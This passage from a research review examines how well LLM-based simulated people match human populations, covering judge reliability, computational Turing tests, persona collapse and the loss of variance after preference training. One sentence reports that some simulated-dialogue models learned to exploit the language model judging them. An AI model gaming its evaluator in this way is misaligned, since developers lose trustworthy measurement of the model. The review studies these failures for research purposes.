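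Results from other checks range from encouraging to poor. In *TwinVoice* (2025), which tests imitations of particular people, the judge had to choose among four options. Its agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.646, compared with 0.673 between the experts themselves, though the check used only 50 items. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had o4-mini count specific kinds of behaviour in conversations, and o4-mini agreed with five annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of style had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's, even after much work on the prompt, which means they account for about 12% of the variation in the human ratings. Models seem to do better when they pick an option or count something definite than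 when they give an overall impression, which is what judging believability usually requires.

Judging whether an account suits a fisherman also requires recognising how a fisherman differs from a schoolteacher. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving judges two turns of dialogue from novels, screenplays and videos and asking which of several described characters was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

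Zhou and colleagues' selection method probably exaggerates the gap. They discarded every exchange on which another model, Qwen-max, assigned more than 50% confidence to the right answer, and kept 28,565 of more than 110,000. This removed many items that models usually get right, but kept those that only people find easy. Still, anyone using a model from that period to rate fidelity to a persona should first have checked that it could tell the personas apart.

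Models have become fairly good at the simpler task of telling which text is human. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human dialogue out of a pair 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76% of the time. Models do worse on recorded speech. Nine models that judged the recorded conversations in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45%, far below the human judges' 73%, and several labelled most dialogues as human.

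### Judges and agents from the same family

If GPT-4o judges agents that run on GPT-4o-mini, it may fail to detect habits that it shares with them. Bougie and Watanabe warn that this could inflate their scores. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the scores themselves, because nearly all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and a bias toward that model's style would raise every system's score.

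In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of favouritism in four families of open models. Judges from every family compared the same pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. To separate bias from differences in quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 percentage points, while Llama had the smallest at 3.4 and Gemma the largest at 8.4. Checking only whether judges preferred their own family's answers to other families' made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi hardly at all, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

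An earlier paper, *Play Favorites* (2025), found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Family bias is therefore common but not universal, and usually modest. Answer order can matter more. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the same two answers were swapped.

These experiments used general prompts, such as requests for advice or explanations, so they don't show how large the bias is for believability. Sentipolis shows little sign of it. Claude and DeepSeek rated agents running on GPT-5.2 the most believable, while GPT-5.1 rated those running on Kimi, a model from another company, highest. GPT-4 also identified the Smallville schedules as too detailed, even though a GPT model had written them.

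The bias may come from a preference for predictable text, which would be more worrying for simulated populations. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to other families' text. Accounting for this difference removed 61% of the family effect, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused it. If judges also favour predictable text when they rate believability, they will tend to reward typical answers. A developer who used such a judge to choose among versions of the village could end up with a higher-scoring version in which more people get up at seven.

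### Questions with an answer key

Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, measured believability without relying on a judge's taste. They defined it as consistency and robustness. Their test, SimulateBench, covers 65 characters from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *Friends*, with profiles averaging 3,277 tokens, about sixteen times as long as those in Smallville. The model plays a character and answers multiple-choice questions about the character's fixed traits, social roles and relationships, and its consistency score is the share it answers correctly.

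For robustness, the researchers change one detail of a profile, for instance by making the character 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years old, and update the questions to match. They calculate the standard deviation of the accuracy across the versions, σ, and divide it by the average accuracy, μ:

RCoV = σ / μ

A lower RCoV means that the changes affect the model's accuracy less, but a model with a low RCoV can still be inaccurate. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged only 46% accuracy on the versions that differed in age, with an RCoV of 0.006. The larger Vicuna-13B averaged 62%, with an RCoV of 0.024.

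Every question includes the option that there isn't enough information to answer, which is correct when the profile doesn't contain the answer. Most errors came from these questions. GPT-4 answered 97% of the relationship questions correctly when the profile contained the answer and 6% when it didn't. Xiao and colleagues call such errors "simulation hallucination", and give the example of a model that played Homer Simpson and described him as Christian although his profile didn't mention religion. But Homer goes to church in the series, and a man asked about his religion wouldn't reply that he lacked the information. On these questions, models score higher for staying within the profile, even when that makes them less convincing as the character.

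The 2023 scores are out of date, but the definition is still useful as a minimum, because an agent that forgets its own job isn't believable. However, the test involves no observer and doesn't compare characters with one another, so all twenty villagers could answer every question about their personas correctly and still describe the same day.

### The computational Turing test

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, replaced the judge with a trained classifier. They collected real replies from three social media sites, taking 20 from each of 250 users on X and 492 on Reddit's politics forum. The 59 "users" from Bluesky were clusters of similar accounts. Nine open-weight models then wrote a one-sentence reply to each of the same messages in the user's style. Eight were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion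 parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to tell human texts from simulated ones, using equal numbers of each, and tested it on texts it hadn't seen. To compare meaning, they calculated the cosine similarity between each simulated reply and the user's real reply, as Smallville's program did to score relevance. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also used features that people can interpret, such as word length, emojis, toxicity and the frequency of words from 194 topics, to find what distinguished the simulated texts from the human ones.

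They started with a prompt that only asked for a short reply, and added one thing at a time.

| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A persona that GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Falls by about 2 to 6 points |
| Related posts by the same user | Falls by a further 2 to 10 points |
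| Fine-tuning (further training) on the earlier replies | Mixed; often helps models trained to follow instructions, but makes some others easier to detect |

When the models were given only a persona, the BERT classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every site. Each model's best combination of additions usually lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 10 points. For base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, this left it mostly between 75% and 85%. Pagan and colleagues also had the models write 20 candidates for each reply and used a separate classifier to pick the most human-looking one. This typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to the 50% expected from guessing. Their summary gives an accuracy range of 70–80% without tying it to any single condition.

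The result for personas matters most here because many simulations give an agent only a persona. A persona may describe a user as sarcastic and interested in politics, but unlike ten real replies, it doesn't show what that person's sarcasm looks like in writing. The comparison didn't include interviews or life histories, which other researchers use to reproduce people's answers rather than their writing style.

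The base models were generally harder to detect than the instruction-trained ones, which fits the suspicion that instruction training made Smallville's residents too polite. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the smaller models. Emotional language and toxicity helped separate human from simulated text even in the best condition. Before the improvements, emojis and hashtags had helped identify text from many models on X, but afterwards average word length became the most useful clue on all three sites.

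### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Suppose a message announces a new harbour fee and the real fisherman replies "they'll just raise it again next year". An agent's reply of "lol good luck with that" sounds human but makes a different point, while "It is likely that this fee will increase again in the future" makes the same point but sounds like a machine.

Pagan and colleagues found that the prompts that made replies hardest to detect also made them less similar to what the user had said. On Bluesky, median similarity fell from 0.34 with the persona prompt to 0.28 with the best combination (a caption gives 0.26). It fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. They then compared two ways of choosing among the 20 candidates.

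| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best combination, most human-looking candidate | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best combination, candidate closest to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

In Pagan and colleagues' results, human-likeness and accuracy of meaning look unrelated within a set of candidate replies, although they conclude that the two are competing goals. Choosing the most human-looking candidate and choosing the one most accurate in meaning gave the same pick 5–10% of the time, where random picks would match 5% of the time. If human-sounding replies were systematically worse in meaning, the overlap should be below 5%. Choosing the most human-looking candidate also left similarity in meaning about the same as it was without selection.

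The loss of meaning came earlier, when the researchers added the user's other posts to the prompt. Perhaps those posts contained opinions that didn't fit the new message, and the models borrowed them. Making an agent sound more like a person doesn't make it say what that person would say, so researchers who want both have to measure both.

A simulation also couldn't achieve the bottom row's result in practice, because choosing the closest candidate requires the real reply. Nobody knows how high the similarity could go. The same user might have answered the same message differently on another day, so even a perfect imitation wouldn't score 1.

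### Why classifiers succeed where people fail

Human judges do much worse than these classifiers. In the Reddit experiment with whole discussions, the judges were right 61% of the time. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen recorded 178 round-by-round assessments, of which 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided.

Part of the difference may come from the models. The Finnish judges assessed text from GPT-5.2, and half of the Reddit comparison used GPT-4o, while Pagan and colleagues tested no large commercial model. But the other half of the Reddit comparison used Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the largest model in the computational test. The judges were right only 56% of the time on that half, even though they read whole threads and BERT was given one sentence.

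The classifier's main advantage is its training. For Reddit, researchers matched 9,840 replies from each model with as many human messages, which gave BERT thousands of labelled examples to learn from. A judge in an experiment reads only a handful and usually has to rely on what they already believe about machines. People do respond to wording. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that differences in language between two respondents predicted which one an interrogator would choose, both with GPT-4 and with GPT-5. But people may misinterpret a real difference, as the Finnish judges did when they trusted colloquial speech.

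Small differences also become easier to detect over many replies. If a classifier labels 75% of single replies correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 replies from each account will classify more than 99% of accounts correctly. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise found that simulated posts on X were plausible individually but had consistent patterns that distinguished them from real ones. Whether this matters depends on the use. Someone talking to a simulated customer is unlikely to notice that its words are slightly too long on average, but the difference would be a problem for a researcher studying how language spreads online.

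A good score also loses its value once developers train their agents to achieve it. Some of the models in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* learned to exploit the language model judging them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore recommends retraining the classifier after every update to the simulated agents, so that it can detect any new differences.

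A classifier trained on many texts can also detect a lack of variety. In the village where real residents get up at five or nine and simulated ones at seven, no single account looks odd. A classifier trained on enough accounts would learn that the residents who get up at seven are simulated, and would be right every time. A researcher couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it had detected sameness or some quirk of style, and would still have to look at the features it used.

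In the village where the program assigns the hours five and nine at random, half the agents have the wrong hours, but the same classifier would do no better than guessing because it reads each account without knowing whose it is. BERT also read the social media replies without knowing whose they were, so its accuracy could be 50% even if every simulated user wrote in somebody else's voice.

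## Why agents built on one model behave alike, and when it matters

Twenty agents with different personas may all get up at seven. Researchers have attributed this kind of similarity to the text that models learn from, the later training that makes models helpful, personas with too little detail, and the use of one model for all the agents. The evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others.

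### Learning to predict text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that this stage produces the average persona because it rewards common, mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, also see next-word prediction as one cause of the problem.

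The argument is incomplete, because pretraining doesn't reward a model for always giving the most common answer. The penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training text. Suppose half the villagers in that text get up at five and half at nine. A model that gives each hour a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives five o'clock 99% and nine o'clock 1% has an average penalty of 2.31, because its penalty is large whenever the next word is "nine".

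The variety can still get lost in other ways. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that training data often leave out or misrepresent minority groups, and that models generally don't capture all the variety in the data they do have. Variety also depends on how a researcher draws answers from the model. If the model gives five o'clock a probability of 51% and the program always takes the likeliest answer, all twenty villagers will get up at five. If the program draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the spread will be right, but the wrong people may get up early, as in the village with randomly assigned hours. How much pretraining itself contributes to the average persona therefore remains mostly conjecture.

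### Learning to be helpful

Developers then turn this "base" model into an assistant. The model usually first imitates example answers. In a further stage, preference training, people or other models compare its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the ideal result of this process as

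new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model playing the fisherman is equally likely to give a gruff answer or a polite one, and the polite one earns one more point of reward. With β = 1, the probability of the polite answer rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 98%. The gruff answer may be just as realistic, but the reward doesn't measure realism. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the pressure toward a single answer in the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty can only hold back.

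Comparisons of the same model before and after this training show the narrowing. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked two versions of Qwen3-14B the same factual questions ten times each. The base version gave essentially the same answer all ten times on 1.0% of the questions, and the assistant version did so on 28.5%. In another model, which Liu tested after each stage of training, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after it had learned from example answers and 4.0% after preference training. A third model, trained with a different recipe, reached only 0.5%, so the size of the effect depends on how developers train the model. The models were not playing characters in these tests, and consistency is often good in factual answers.

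Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to simulated populations. They had small open models play 150 people, each of whom named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. Each simulated person answered twice, because a population can look varied when its members are merely answering at random. If everyone shares one set of associations, one person's two answers will differ from each other as much as two people's answers do. If people really have different associations, each person's own answers will be closer together. The researchers' score is

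|difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

averaged over people and words. Humans scored 15.82, and no model reached that level. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without it. This is a small difference on such a scale, so preference training probably isn't the only reason why the models fell short. The comparison says little about base models, because the only one they tested gave too many invalid answers to include.

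Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made by far the largest comparison, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. Base models predicted participants' behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every case. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, but it has grown with newer models. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

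Binz and colleagues also checked whether later training only makes models' predictions overconfident. If so, a model's most probable answer would stay the same and would match people's choices at least as often as before. It matched them less often, so later training also changes which answers are most probable.

Shapira and colleagues tested how well 120 pairs of base and later-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. But the later-trained model usually predicted better when people played a game only once (57 of 71 comparisons), when they chose between lotteries (62 of 90), and in the first round of the longer bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games.

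Shapira and colleagues conclude that later training moves a model from what people do toward what they approve of. This helps when the two coincide, as they often do in a first encounter, but hurts once players have a history and start to bluff or retaliate. The human players were facing language models, usually without knowing it, so in some of their later moves they may have been reacting to odd opponents. Still, the explanation fits Smallville, where agents rarely refused anything.

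These results all come from open models, because companies rarely release the base versions of their best commercial models. Base models are also awkward to use. Anthis and colleagues note that a base model shown the start of a survey may continue it as if it were a web page instead of answering as a respondent would. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, removing the structured answer format cut the probability that base models assigned to valid decisions from about 90% to below 10%.

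### What a persona changes

Many suspect that a persona changes an agent's label and vocabulary more than how it decides. A game described by Anthis and colleagues shows why this matters. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, but a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People's requests varied widely, with a median of 17, while language models nearly always chose 19 or 20. To make simulated players differ as people do, a persona would have to change how many steps ahead an agent thinks, but "you are a schoolteacher" doesn't indicate how many steps that should be.

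Several experiments show that short personas have little effect. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions of that person's choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was just as small in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. In Murthy and colleagues' tests, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, even with its words scrambled, added more diversity than a persona did. *More Is Not More* (2026) likewise concludes that the diversity of simulated opinions depends on the form of an intervention rather than its amount.

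None of this shows why personas have so little effect. The agents may reason the same way whatever persona they are given, or the persona details may be poor predictors of choices. Even a human who knew someone's age and nationality would struggle to guess which of two gambles that person would choose.

Pushing a model harder to stay in character can cause the opposite problem. Taillandier and colleagues cite research in which agents with forcefully written roles became exaggerated, stereotyped or toxic. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a model trained to please its users may portray a group's most typical member when the group is mentioned. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

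### Errors that don't cancel

In a human survey, one respondent's misunderstanding often offsets another's. Agents built on one model are likely to misunderstand a question in the same way. If each of n agents has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a hundred agents make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average is typically off by 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.71, and the average of a million agents would be about as far off. The actual correlation has to be measured and will vary with the model and the question.

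Some evidence suggests that such errors are specific to each model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compared populations that each ran on a single model. Disagreement fell in all of them after exposure to a range of opinions, but it fell much more in some than in others. When the researchers repeated the test with six models on a second issue, the models ranked in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). A researcher using only one model could easily mistake that model's behaviour for a fact about how people influence each other.

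### How a correct average can mislead

Suppose half the workers in a town work at the harbour and half at hotels, and a researcher asks them to rate their support for a later morning bus from 1 to 7. Harbour workers average 3.5 and hotel workers 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. In a simulation of the town, harbour workers average 3 and hotel workers 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group.

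The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages. For the real workers, the variance within the groups is 1.5², or 2.25. Each group's average is 0.5 away from the overall average of 4, so the variance between the averages is 0.5², or 0.25.

| | Real workers | Simulated workers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 4 | 4 |
| Variance within groups | 2.25 | 0.25 |
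| Variance between groups | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total variance | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Share explained by group | 10% | 80% |

The simulation gets the average exactly right, but its answers have only half the variance of the real town's. It also turns the members of each group into near copies of a stereotype, so knowing where someone works is almost enough to predict what they think. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen harbour worker will be keener on the bus than a randomly chosen hotel worker about 32% of the time in the real town, but only about once in 400 pairs in the simulation.

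Restoring the missing variance can still leave group membership explaining too much of it. A developer could add random variation to each agent's answers until the total variance reached 2.5. The variance within groups would then be 1.5, and the group would still explain 40% of the total, four times too much. The added variation would also be noise rather than opinion, as the developer would discover by asking each agent twice, as Murthy and colleagues did.

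### When the spread decides the outcome

A researcher who only wants to know what a crowd will do as a whole may still need the right spread of differences between individuals. The classic demonstration is sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models. In a model of this kind, a hundred people are deciding whether to join a protest, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join.

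If a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all hundred are protesting. If everyone instead had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start.

A less extreme flattening can also prevent the protest. If every threshold moves 1% of the way toward the average, the lowest rises from 0 to 0.495. Nobody is then willing to protest first, so nobody protests, even though the thresholds keep 98% of their original variance.

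Matching the variance isn't enough either. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the average rises by only 0.01, but nobody joins the first protester, so one person acts instead of a hundred. No survey could measure real people's thresholds this precisely, so predicting what one particular crowd will do may be hopeless with any kind of agent. A simulation could more reasonably estimate how often protests spread through such crowds by running many of them, but only if the spread of the agents' thresholds resembles that of real people's.

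### When identical agents will do

Other social patterns can arise even when people all decide the same way. In Schelling's housing model, families differ in type and in where they live, but they all follow the same rule, and segregation still results. Wu and colleagues cite a version with language-model agents that also produced segregation, even though the agents were somewhat alike.

They suggest deciding how much variety a study needs by asking whether its research question could still be answered if every agent were the population average. Questions about whether a market can reach a stable price or which way average opinion is moving may still be answerable, but questions about inequality, polarisation, tipping points or the influence of small minorities are not.

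The test is useful, but researchers have to apply it to the process they are studying, not just to the wording of the question. The number of people who will protest is a total, yet giving everyone the average threshold changes it from a hundred to zero. When people influence each other, the direction of average opinion can also depend on the spread. A researcher who doesn't yet know how the process works can't be sure that the question passes, and would do better to run the simulation with several amounts of variety and see whether the result changes.

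Wu and colleagues also argue that a simulation with the right average but too little variance can support some claims and not others. Their example is a game in which players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but far fewer fell in between. A researcher could reasonably report that guesses cluster around certain numbers, but the exact percentages would be unreliable, and the researcher could learn little about a real player from any single agent's path. If the average is wrong as well, the simulation may not be informative about people at all. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed had checked the variance.

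Another doubt about identical agents is whether simulating them adds anything. In a "voter model", where everyone follows the same rule for copying others, mathematicians can calculate how fast the group will reach agreement without simulating anyone. An expensive simulation with language models has to offer more than such a calculation. Taillandier and colleagues propose checking this by replacing the agents with simple ones that never interact and that choose at random in the same proportions as the originals. If the large-scale result stays the same, the agents' conversations probably don't help explain it.

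### The case for optimism

Anthis and colleagues regard the lack of diversity as one of five solvable problems, along with bias, excessive agreeableness, human-like results produced by unhuman means, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. To increase diversity, they recommend prompts with much more personal detail, for example from interviews, and further training on social science data. They also suggest asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing a person.

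Binz and colleagues' results give some support for further training. Centaur, a model trained on data from human experiments, predicted behaviour better in tasks outside its training, with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. That is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, so later training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, and whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

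The most impressive result that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 study by Hewitt and others of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, and ordinary people predicted 84%. These figures appear to be correlations, because an early version of GPT-3 scored −9%. A correlation of 0.91 would account for about 83% of the variation, which is still very good. But an average effect is the difference between two averages, and a model can predict it without representing how much people differ. The result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' position, since they accept simulations for some questions about averages.

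Both papers also support using simulations to explore ideas before testing them on people. Anthis and colleagues also recommend them for pilot studies, partly to estimate how large an effect will be in the full study. But too little variance among the agents can make the full study too small. Suppose a campaign raises support for the later bus by one point among people whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 36 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If simulated agents show the same one-point rise but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the calculation gives about 4 per group, and a study of real people that small would usually miss the effect.

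## Comparisons with human survey and personality data

Large surveys record thousands of people's answers along with details about who they are. A researcher can use those details to write a persona for each respondent, have a language model answer the same questions as each persona, and check whether its answers vary as much as the real ones.

### From American voters to the World Values Survey

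Argyle and colleagues (2023) popularised this method in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person backstories for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, using details such as age, race, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then continued each backstory with a vote for president. The simulated votes correlated with the real ones at between 0.90 and 0.94 in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. The researchers also compared how strongly different answers were related to each other, and found similar patterns among the real and simulated respondents.

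GPT-3 had clearly learned a lot about how groups of Americans differ, but predicting votes was a weak test of variety. The backstory included the person's party, which is enough to predict how most Americans vote. A vote also has only two common values, so a simulation that gets the totals right will almost always get the spread right too.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt toward social and political groups. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those of the human respondents, but its ratings varied less. The researchers then ran the same regressions on both sets of ratings to estimate, for instance, how much warmer older people feel toward a group than otherwise similar younger people. They found that 48% of the coefficients from ChatGPT's ratings differed significantly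 from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. ChatGPT's ratings also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt or sent the same prompt again three months later.

In *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared free-text answers from four models with those from 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others, from outside the group, answered as they imagined a member would. The models' answers often resembled the outsiders' answers more than the members', and they varied less than the members' answers did. Prompting with a name typical of the group instead of a group label and making the model's choice of words more random both helped, but neither removed the problem.

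The models in these three papers are now old, but newer work has found the same loss of variance. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated Singaporeans with real ones on 27 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question. On eight questions, seven of them about ethics, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. But on homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans, the simulation kept 66–70% of the human variance.

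A model may lose this variety even when it can describe how people's answers are distributed. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model could describe seven different distributions but gave a single answer in over 94% of calls when it had to draw from them. Such a model might correctly describe a village where half the people get up at five and half at nine, and still answer "five" nearly every time it plays a villager.

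Other methods lose variance too. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compares language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The language models kept 84–85% of the human variance, while the random forest kept 72%. But the random forest predicted more individual answers exactly (58% against 52%), which is another example of the conflict between individual fidelity and distributional realism.

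### Measuring the shape of a population

Variance describes answers to one question at a time. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 questions together to study *persona collapse*, in which agents with different personas cluster into a few patterns of response.

The researchers built personas by randomly combining values of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, social class, hobbies and medical history. Each persona also had a low, neutral or high level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They discarded 856 of the 2,000 combinations because they were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144. Eight models then played every persona and rated themselves from 1 to 5 on the 44 statements of a standard personality questionnaire.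 The researchers compared these ratings with the answers of 2,058 Americans to the same questionnaire.

Each person or agent is then a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one for each statement. The researchers described the cloud of points with four measures.

*Coverage* is the share of the human cloud that the agents reach. Around each person, draw a sphere just large enough to touch that person's k-th nearest fellow respondent, and check whether any agent falls inside:

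coverage = (people with at least one agent in their sphere) / (all people)

The *Hopkins statistic* measures clustering. Pick random spots in the region that the agents occupy and measure the distance u from each spot to the nearest agent. Then pick the same number of agents at random and measure the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the agents are scattered at random, the two kinds of distance are similar and H is about 0.5. If the agents are tightly clustered, a random spot is usually far from all of them while each agent is close to another, so H approaches 1. If the agents are evenly spaced, H falls toward 0.

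*Local intrinsic dimension* estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring points differ. On a line, doubling the distance you search takes in twice as many neighbours; on a flat surface it takes in four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. If r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_k are the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours, in order, the estimate is

dimension = −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_k) for i from 1 to k − 1)

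The last measure, the *effective number of answer options*, uses the share p of the population that chose each answer to a question:

E = 1 / Σp²

E is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each answer. It equals 5 if all five answers are equally common and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 84% of agents answer "3", 8% answer "1" and 8% answer "5". The sum is 0.7056 + 0.0064 + 0.0064 = 0.7184, so E is about 1.4. Although the agents use three of the five options, their answers are not much more varied than if they all chose the same one.

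That example is close to the behaviour of CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on characters from literature. It answered "3" 83.7% of the time and never used "2" or "4". The table gives the results for people and for all eight models, the last four of which have special training for role-play.

| | Coverage | Local dimension | Hopkins | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
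| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 |

Seven of the eight models cluster more than people do, use fewer answer options and vary in at most half as many dimensions. Qwen3-4B reaches 80% of the human spheres, but its local dimension is only 7.3. The human coverage of 1.00 is a slightly unfair target, because even 1,144 new people from the same population would miss some spheres. Their expected coverage would be 0.89 if k is 5, a common choice.

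Adding agents doesn't make a simulated population much more varied. Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurements with random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. As the subsets grew, the human ones soon reached nearly full coverage, while the models gained little coverage or dimension and their clustering got worse. A simulation with a million personas would probably have similar gaps.

Some of the clustering may come from the personas themselves. Five traits with three levels each allow only 243 combinations, so a model that bases its answers on those levels and ignores the other attributes will produce at most 243 clusters. The five traits may also explain why most of the models have a local dimension close to five. Real people aren't restricted to three levels of extraversion. But the researchers also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real respondents, and a plot of its answers still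 shows separate clusters, whereas people's answers spread out evenly.

### Varied in the wrong way

MiniMax-M2-Her has low coverage, with none of its agents in 94% of the human spheres. On the other measures, it looks like the best model in the table. It has no clustering, uses the answer options more evenly than people do, and varies in more dimensions.

Its answers probably vary too freely. The questionnaire includes one statement about being talkative and another about tending to be quiet, and people who strongly agree with the first usually disagree with the second. An agent that answers each statement almost independently may strongly agree with both, which puts it in a part of the space that contains hardly any people. For the same reason, completely random answers would give nearly the maximum number of effective options and a high dimension.

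The models' self-introductions fit this explanation. Xiao and colleagues had every persona introduce itself three times and calculated how much of the variation in style came from differences between personas. The share was 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her, so three introductions by one persona differed almost as much as introductions by three different personas. Murthy and colleagues asked each simulated person about colours twice to avoid mistaking this kind of variation for differences between people.

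### Following the persona too closely

Models that follow their personas better may not produce more realistic populations. Xiao and colleagues tested this by calculating the rank correlation, ρ, between the trait level a persona specified and the agent's score for that trait. They also measured the gap between agents with high and low levels of a trait, relative to the spread within each group (Cohen's d). Every model with ρ above 0.9 had a d above 6. Qwen3-32B had both the highest ρ (0.94) and the largest d (13.7).

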